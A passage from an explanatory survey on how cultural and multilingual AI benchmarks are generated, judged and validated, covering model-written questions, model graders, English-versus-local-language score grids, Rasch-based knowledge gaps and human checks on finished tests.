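|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote it | 75 (100%) | 60 (60%) |
| A person who knows all 100 facts | 60 (80%) | 100 (100%) |

The 15 wrong answers have the same effect as a translated answer key. They bring in the source culture through the model's beliefs instead of through translation, so a local person who answers correctly loses marks. Local reviewers can find and correct these answers. The 25 missing questions are harder to deal with because nothing in the test shows that they are missing. Other models that learned from similar text may have many of the same gaps, so their scores would also be too high.

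mCSQA shows a mild form of this. GPT-3.5 scored 77.0% on the English questions and 53.0% on the Russian ones. The shares of questions it had answered correctly while helping to build the test were 78.6% and 53.8%, so its score is mostly a record of the sorting. If it wrote a question with a bad key and then made the same mistake when answering, the question went straight into the easy set. This can't have happened often, because people's answers matched the key on 87% to 97% of the sampled test questions.

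GPT-3.5 also got many of its own questions wrong, and Sakai and colleagues infer that writing and answering questions are separate abilities. The model could get them wrong because the answers came from ConceptNet, not from its own memory. An outside source can reduce the circularity, but it limits the test to what the source contains.

The best evidence on difficulty comes from English reading tests. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two respected tests, CondaQA and DROP, from the original Wikipedia passages. They kept a question only if one of them judged it valid and at least two of three people gave the same answer. Researchers who compared generated and human-written material often preferred the generated material because it followed the instructions more closely.

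The generated versions were nonetheless easier for models. On DROP, all five models scored between 17 and 25 points higher. On CondaQA, the models' ranking also changed. GPT-4o came last on the human-written questions and first on the generated ones, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from first to third. The samples were small, so some of this change in ranking may be due to chance.

The study gives little evidence that models have an advantage on questions they wrote. GPT-4 Turbo gained only 3 points on the CondaQA questions it had written, less than GPT-4o, o3-mini or Qwen2.5 did. The questions seem to have been easier for models in general, perhaps because they were shorter and more uniform. CondaQA is a reading test that supplies the passage, so the study can't show what happens when a model lacks the knowledge to write a question.

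Putri and colleagues accept that their generated test could be seen as measuring only how far other models lag behind GPT-4. They still consider it useful for Sundanese, where few models came close to GPT-4.

### Topics from people, facts from documents

Giving the model topics that local people have chosen is an easy remedy that partly works. It kept the komodo from dominating the output, and GPT-4o, given a list of cultural topics, wrote stories that native speakers found as relevant as their own. But GPT-4 Turbo still responded to the topic "era" with a question about the Soviet Union.

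*CultureSynth* supplies the facts as well, through a method called retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model first looks up documents and then writes from them. The process goes from a list of topics to a finished item:

1. The team merged five library classification systems, including the American Dewey system and its Chinese and Japanese counterparts, into 12 broad topics and 130 narrower ones.
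2. GPT-4, told to answer from a local's perspective, expanded these into more than 300 detailed topics and about 1,000 keywords for each language.
3. Software fetched the Wikipedia pages for each keyword in English and in the target language, and a model discarded pages without cultural content.
4. A model extracted facts from the remaining pages, wrote a question about each fact in the target language, and then wrote a detailed answer.

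The result was 19,360 question-answer pairs in Arabic, Chinese, French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. Two native speakers per language checked 120 pairs. On average, they found 95.8% of the questions clear and 83.9% culturally relevant, and they found 98.8% of the answers good. Only 67% of the Korean questions were culturally relevant, compared with 95% of the Spanish ones. The team released a smaller set of 4,149 pairs that people had checked.

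The annotators compared the answers with Wikipedia, so the 98.8% shows that the model copied its source faithfully, not that people in Korea would give the same answers. Using local documents also doesn't fully remove the model's influence, because GPT-4 generated the keywords used to find them. If a custom was missing from its training data, the software wouldn't have looked for a page about it.

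Zeng and colleagues remove that dependence by drawing the topics from the documents. Their method first discards entries such as dates and measurements, and keeps articles that are typical of their theme and read as connected text. It then picks out groups of similar articles that are nearly all in one language, so nobody has to label anything as cultural. Professional linguists rated the resulting topics as more culturally specific than those from an earlier collection in all six languages they checked.

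Zeng and colleagues used the topics to write training exercises, not test questions, but their results suggest that the choice of topics matters. Exercises based on the selected topics raised Qwen3-32B's score on a hard version of CulturalBench from 44.6% to 47.0%. Exercises based on random Wikipedia articles lowered it to 43.3%. These exercises also lowered the score on BLEnD but raised it on two other tests. Zeng and colleagues warn of a "self-reinforcing loop" when models expand their own lists of topics, because the models tend to drift back to Western perspectives.

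Giving a model source documents doesn't guarantee valid questions either. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) judged fewer than half of 250 items sampled from the Icelandic part of a test that Gemini 1.5 Pro had written from Wikipedia in 306 languages to be valid. One item, based on an article about the philosopher Salvör Nordal, asks which couple had a son called Sigurjón Nordal, a name that isn't in the article. The answer key gives Salvör's parents.

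### A second model as judge

Checking thousands of items by hand is slow, so some teams ask another model to do it. *From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness* (2026) describes open-ended cultural questions that a model wrote from national school curricula. On average, GPT-5.2 rated them 8.56 out of 10 for cultural appropriateness and 7.78 for how natural the language was. People also inspected all the Korean items and found that most questions captured the main point of the lesson.

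A model's grades for questions about a culture are only as reliable as its knowledge of that culture. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models that score other models' replies. Given four replies to a prompt about one of ten cultures, the best model picked the right one 76.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Most of the models relied more on surface features, such as explicit mentions of a culture, than on the substance of the reply. Such a model might approve a question because it mentions Java, even if the answer is wrong there.

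*CultureSynth* also used a model to mark the answers in its final test. ChatGPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of Gemma 2 27B, using the generated answer as a reference. The score is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost. ChatGPT-4o itself scored 76, Qwen2.5-72B scored 36 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5. *CultureSynth* then repeated the marking with Qwen3-32B, which agreed with ChatGPT-4o on 85% of the comparisons and ranked the same two models highest. This is good evidence that ChatGPT-4o didn't win simply by favouring itself, but weaker evidence that the reference answers were right, since both judges used the same ones.

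### What native speakers can and can't repair

In the Icelandic study, Ingimundarson and colleagues also examined a test that GPT-4o wrote from Wikipedia and people then checked and corrected. They found it much better than the unchecked test, but it still had errors. Part of the difference may come from using GPT-4o instead of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Some newer projects give the model a much smaller role. For *CulturALL* (2026), a model fills in only the region and topic of each item, and annotators review and complete the rest. For MSQA, native speakers wrote the questions, and Chen and colleagues used models only to check them. Native speakers reviewed every item in the Igbo benchmark to avoid depending on synthetic generation.

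Reviewers can remove the Cold War question and accept Pendet as a Balinese dance, but they can add questions the model never wrote only if someone also asks them what is missing. They are then writing native items.

The savings are also smaller than $0.002 per question suggests. A model cuts the cost of writing questions almost to zero, but local people still have to answer and review them. Putri and colleagues spent more than $3,000 on their human-written set, about a dollar per question, which covered five people answering each one. The answer key for the generated questions came from GPT-4 Turbo alone.

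## How can one check that a rebuilt benchmark tests more than one culture?

Reviewers can approve every item in a rebuilt benchmark and still miss a fault in the benchmark as a whole. A reviewer who reads one Sundanese question at a time can't tell whether most of the answers match the American ones. They also can't tell whether a model with a low score lacks knowledge of West Java or just reads Sundanese poorly. Developers have to compare scores across the whole test to find out.

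### Changing the language and the place separately

The grid that Ying and colleagues built from BLEnD's shared questions is a simple way to make this comparison. They asked the same everyday questions about the US and about another country, both in English and in that country's language. These are Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the English and Chinese part, with 500 questions in each cell:

| | About the US | About China |
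|---|---|---|
| Asked in English | 83 | 70 |
| Asked in Chinese | 82 | 76 |

Each row compares places in the same language. Claude scored 13 points lower on China than on the US in English and 6 points lower in Chinese, so it probably knows less about China, although the Chinese answer key may also be stricter. Each column compares languages on questions about the same place. On questions about the US, Claude scored one point lower in Chinese than in English, so it reads Chinese about as well as English. On questions about China, it scored six points higher in Chinese.

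A translated American benchmark fills only the US column. Its scores of 83 and 82 would suggest that the model works about as well for Chinese users as for American ones.

Switching to Chinese was worth seven points more on questions about China than on questions about the US. This difference roughly estimates how much Chinese helps the model recall facts about China, apart from any effect of reading skill. The margin of error would be about seven points either way if the four cells were independent samples, but it is probably smaller because both languages had the same questions. Some of the difference may also come from marking, because an English reply about China has to match an English translation of what Chinese people answered, and a dish, for example, can have several English names.

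Ying and colleagues used only one country per language, so their grid can't show how a model's knowledge varies among places that share a language. The results of *SemEval-2026 Task 7* help here, because the new short-answer questions cover three Arabic-speaking countries. GPT-4.1 scored as follows:

| | Egypt | Saudi Arabia | Morocco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked in Arabic | 64.6 | 61.4 | 31.2 |
| Asked in English | 58.2 | 54.4 | 43.4 |

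In Arabic, the model scores 33 points lower on questions about Morocco than on questions about Egypt. In English, the gap is 15 points. Difficulty with Arabic can't explain the gap in English, so the model probably knows less about Morocco. The other 18 points of the Arabic gap may come from Moroccan vocabulary, since the software accepted only answers that matched the words local people used. A developer who tested only in Arabic would overestimate how much the model has to learn about Morocco.

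The competition includes 13 new places with questions in both English and one local language. GPT-4.1 did better in the local language for eight of them and in English for the other five (Morocco, the Basque Country, Ireland, Ecuador and Sri Lanka). Testing in both languages is therefore safer than guessing which will show more of what a model knows.

The language of a question can also change which culture a model's answer reflects. Jain and Chopra wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health and business that did not suggest any culture, and put them to five models in six languages. They translated the replies into English and had another model judge which culture each one reflected. It mostly picked the culture associated with the language of the question. Naming the place in every question keeps this effect out of the grid, but Branco and colleagues object that it also hides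 which culture the model would have assumed.

### Poor reading or missing knowledge?

A model may recall more facts about Greece in Greek than in English but process Greek text less accurately. The first effect raises its score on Greek-language questions about Greece and the second lowers it, so a single score shows only their combined effect. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *The Masked Advantage* for 79 models and 13 languages besides English.

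The study used two kinds of multiple-choice question. The culture-agnostic ones came from the translated version of MMLU by Singh and colleagues. The culture-specific ones came from local exams and similar sources, and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. Native speakers then dropped poor translations and questions that didn't need local knowledge. Every model answered both kinds in English and in the local language.

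The local exams may be harder than MMLU, so Zhang and colleagues used a Rasch model, which test makers have long used to separate a person's ability from a question's difficulty:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. When ability is one unit higher it is 73%, and when it is one unit lower it is 27%. Each question has a single difficulty, which is the same in both languages. Each language model has four abilities for every local language, one for each combination of question type and language. A computer finds the values that best fit all the right and wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues then subtract:

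- global gap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on culture-agnostic questions
- local gap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on culture-specific questions
- knowledge gap = local gap − global gap

If all the questions of one kind were equally difficult, the knowledge gap between two languages would be the difference between their values of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of right answers in each language.

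| | Right in English | Right in Greek | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture-agnostic questions | 60% | 45% | −0.61 |
| Questions about Greece | 50% | 48% | −0.08 |

The model does worse in Greek on both kinds of question, but the drop is much smaller on questions about Greece (−0.08) than on the others (−0.61). The knowledge gap is therefore −0.08 − (−0.61) = +0.53. On questions about Greece, something about asking in Greek seems to make up for most of the model's weaker reading of the language.

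The global gap was negative for every model in every language, averaging −0.79. With a gap of that size, a model that has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly in English has about a 51% chance in the local language. The local gap was mixed overall, but clearly positive for Chinese and French and usually positive for strong models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of model-language combinations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a low score in a local language often hides knowledge the model has.

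This pattern could also arise because the two sets of questions were written in different languages. The culture-agnostic questions come from MMLU, which was written in English, so their Greek versions are translations. The questions about Greece were written in Greek, so their English versions are translations. Models might do a little better on any question in its original wording, because translation loses something or because the original was in their training data. If so, English would gain on the culture-agnostic questions and Greek on the questions about Greece, and the knowledge gap would be positive even if Greek gave no better access to knowledge about Greece.

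Removing the poor translations reduces this problem but probably doesn't eliminate it. The hired reviewers needed about two hours per set. If that also holds for the largest sets, of 1,000 questions, they spent about seven seconds on each question. Some other sets are very small, with 73 questions in Japanese and 75 in Polish. A cleaner experiment would add culture-agnostic questions that people wrote in Greek and then translated into English.

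Studies of other languages and tasks give less support to the idea of hidden knowledge. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* found that most models already had severe gaps in cultural knowledge in English, and that these gaps were not significantly worse in Igbo. Switching to Igbo mainly lowered the quality of the models' language. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher on cultural knowledge in Igbo.

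Matching the language of the instructions to the culture being tested can lower a model's score. For *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) translated the same short scenes into seven languages and asked native speakers of each which emotion the scene would arouse. White lanterns, for example, suggest mourning in East Asia but may seem peaceful or festive elsewhere. On the Japanese scenes with pictures, the model Gemma 3 27B got 30% right with Japanese instructions, 44% with English ones and 39% with Arabic ones. Arabic instructions are very unlikely to have helped the model recall anything about Japan, so perhaps the Japanese ones were less clear to it.

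Despite these doubts, it is useful to ask every native question in English as well. If a model does badly in Telugu and well in English, it needs more training in Telugu. If it does badly in both, as most models did on Igbo culture, it needs more information about the people who speak the language.

### Do examples from one culture help with another?

A model that generalises across cultures should be able to handle some cultures its developers never prepared it for. Developers can test this by giving the model examples from one culture and questions about another. Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*, using about 3,200 items on 13 Arab countries. Each item is a statement about local life with one right and two wrong continuations.

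In one experiment, four small models received 12 examples from a single country. One method put the examples in front of the question. The other, called DITTO, also trained the model on them to prefer the example answers to its own. Qwen2.5 7B got 51.7% of the multiple-choice questions right without examples and an average of 69.3% with the examples in front of the question.

Examples from outside the Arab world worked about as well. When the examples came before the question, the score was 68.7% with American examples, 69.1% with examples from Aceh in western Indonesia, and 71.1% with examples from Papua in the east. Almheiri and colleagues see this as evidence that cultural common sense transfers. They add that seven of the 12 American examples didn't conflict with Arab values, which may be why they helped.

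The results fit better with the model learning what kind of answer was expected than with it learning about the culture. Twelve examples about American life seem unlikely to teach a model what people do at weddings in Yemen. Examples from the country in question raised Qwen2.5's score by an average of 17.9 points, and examples from the other 12 Arab countries raised it by 17.6. If the examples worked by supplying cultural knowledge, those from the right country should have helped clearly more.

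The other models' results also suggest that the format matters. Gemma 2 9B began at 34.6%, about chance for three options, and gained 22.8 points from DITTO. A model of that size surely knows something about Arab life, so it probably had trouble with the task itself. SILMA and ALLaM, which specialise in Arabic, began at about 70%, and neither method raised their average by more than about a point. ALLaM fell to 55% when Arab examples came before the question but scored 71% with examples from Papua.

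Almheiri and colleagues also tested the models without lettered options, by checking which of the three continuations each model gave the highest probability. Qwen2.5 scored 32.9% this way without examples and 35.8% with Arab ones, both close to the 33% expected by chance. The measure may be too crude to detect knowledge that a model has, since ALLaM, which got 70% of the multiple-choice questions right, scored only 36% on this version. The small gain may therefore be weak evidence that the examples taught Qwen2.5 little about Arab culture.

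To help check whether the gain reflects cross-cultural generalisation, researchers could give the model 12 multiple-choice examples with no cultural content, such as arithmetic questions. If these also raised the score to 69%, the gain would come from familiarity with the format. Almheiri and colleagues don't appear to have tried this. Anyone who uses examples to test for cross-cultural generalisation should include such a control and also report the score without answer options.

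### Reasoning about differences

Questions about breakfast or holidays test whether a model can recall facts about one culture at a time. Someone who works between two cultures also has to predict how people from one will understand the other. A model may be able to list the rules of Spanish table manners but not know which ones a Chinese guest would find awkward. *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a benchmark that tests the ability to make such predictions.

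Four experts in fields such as cultural studies and linguistics drew up 210 concepts, with evidence from scholars within each culture. They compared each concept in Chinese and Spanish and sorted it into one of three groups:

- Some concepts, mostly concrete ones, have a clear counterpart in the other culture.
- Some overlap only in part. The Chinese *guojia* can correspond to either *nación* or *estado* in Spanish, depending on whether the nation or the state is meant.
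- Some have no counterpart. *Yuan*, for example, shouldn't simply become *destino*, the Spanish word for destiny.

A direct translation must use some Spanish word for *yuan*, which turns the question into one about destiny. SAGE keeps such gaps between languages and tests whether a model can detect them. Its questions are set in 15 situations, such as food festivals and art exhibitions, and don't name the concept. Many of the wrong options are based on common misunderstandings between cultures.

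Guo and colleagues count 4,530 questions, although their breakdown suggests that 1,365 of these may be counted twice. GPT-4o scored about 41% in Chinese and 40% in Spanish. If the multiple-choice questions had four options, guessing on those and on the true-or-false questions would give about 26% overall, yet one small Llama model scored 4%. Guo and colleagues counted missing replies as wrong, so some models may have failed mostly by not answering in the required form. GPT-3.5 Turbo also came within three points of GPT-4o, a much stronger model, so it is doubtful that the scores mainly reflect reasoning.

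As a useful extra step in SAGE, Guo and colleagues repeated the questions with a one-sentence definition of the concept, and again with a detailed explanation of how the two cultures differ. Scores usually rose with each addition, most for abstract concepts such as spiritual ones. The researchers infer that the models often contained the knowledge but didn't use it.

A model that judges a situation correctly after being given an explanation of *yuan* may not have known the concept before. To show that a model has knowledge it fails to apply, one would have to ask it to explain *yuan* without help, then count how often it explains the concept correctly but misjudges the situation.

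### Checks on a finished benchmark

Suppose a team has rebuilt an American benchmark for four cultures, B to E, with 100 four-option questions about each. Before using it to compare models, the team could give the test to different people. The percentages in this table are invented.

| Percentage right | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American answers | 30 | 30 | 84 | 32 | 44 |
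| Local people | 92 | 90 | 93 | 57 | 83 |
| Outsiders | 34 | 80 | 88 | 34 | 59 |
| A language model | 55 | 82 | 90 | 53 | 70 |

The team asks Americans the same questions about the US and grades their most common answers against each culture's new answer key. The result is the score a model would get by assuming every culture is like the US. A direct translation that keeps the original key gives 100%. The version for culture D gives 84%, so only 16 of its 100 questions can distinguish a model that knows D from one that knows only the US. The D version needs more questions whose answers differ from the American ones.

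A low score for the American answers isn't enough to show that the questions test knowledge of another culture. For culture C, most American answers are wrong, yet people who have never lived there get 80% of the questions right without looking anything up. They probably recognise the right option by its name, as a model might with Chuseok. The test would be harder to pass without knowledge of C if outsiders couldn't tell the options apart so easily.

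In culture E, local people get only 57% right, so something is wrong with the questions or the key. Perhaps the questions have several good answers and the key accepts only one. The people tested should not be those who supplied the answers, and the two groups should differ in age and background. BLEnD's answers for West Java came from five people under 30, so testing older people there would show how much the key depends on age. Local scores are also a better standard for judging the model than 100%. The model scores 37 points below local people in B but only 4 points below them in E, where they also do badly.

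The model's average of 70% depends heavily on its scores in C and D, where outsiders do about as well. In B, the only version that passes all the checks, it scores 55%. Developers should therefore publish the score for every culture and point out the lowest.

Averages from real tests can mislead in the same way. On Dai and colleagues' text-only scenes, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly higher average than GPT-4o, but its lowest score was 36% (in Japanese), while GPT-4o's was 40% (in Chinese). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% in English and 30% in Japanese.

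Dai and colleagues also report how much each model's scores vary between languages. This figure cannot replace the lowest score, because a model can score poorly in every language. Aya Vision 8B's scores varied least on these scenes but averaged under 40%.

If a model scores 55% on 100 questions about one culture, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so in a benchmark with 30 cultures the lowest score will usually be low partly by chance. Local people's score on the same questions helps show whether errors in the answer key also lowered it.

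When the wrong options are other countries' answers, as in BLEnD, developers can count how often a model wrongly picks each country's answer. If it picks the American one much more often than the others, it is probably relying on what it knows about American life.

The checks with people needn't cost much. If ten local people and ten outsiders answered all 100 questions for each of the four cultures, they would give 8,000 answers. At 20 seconds each, that is about 44 hours of work, which would cost roughly $670 to $1,270 at the hourly rates in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* Finding ten more local people for each culture may be harder, since some projects have found only one to three people for a language.
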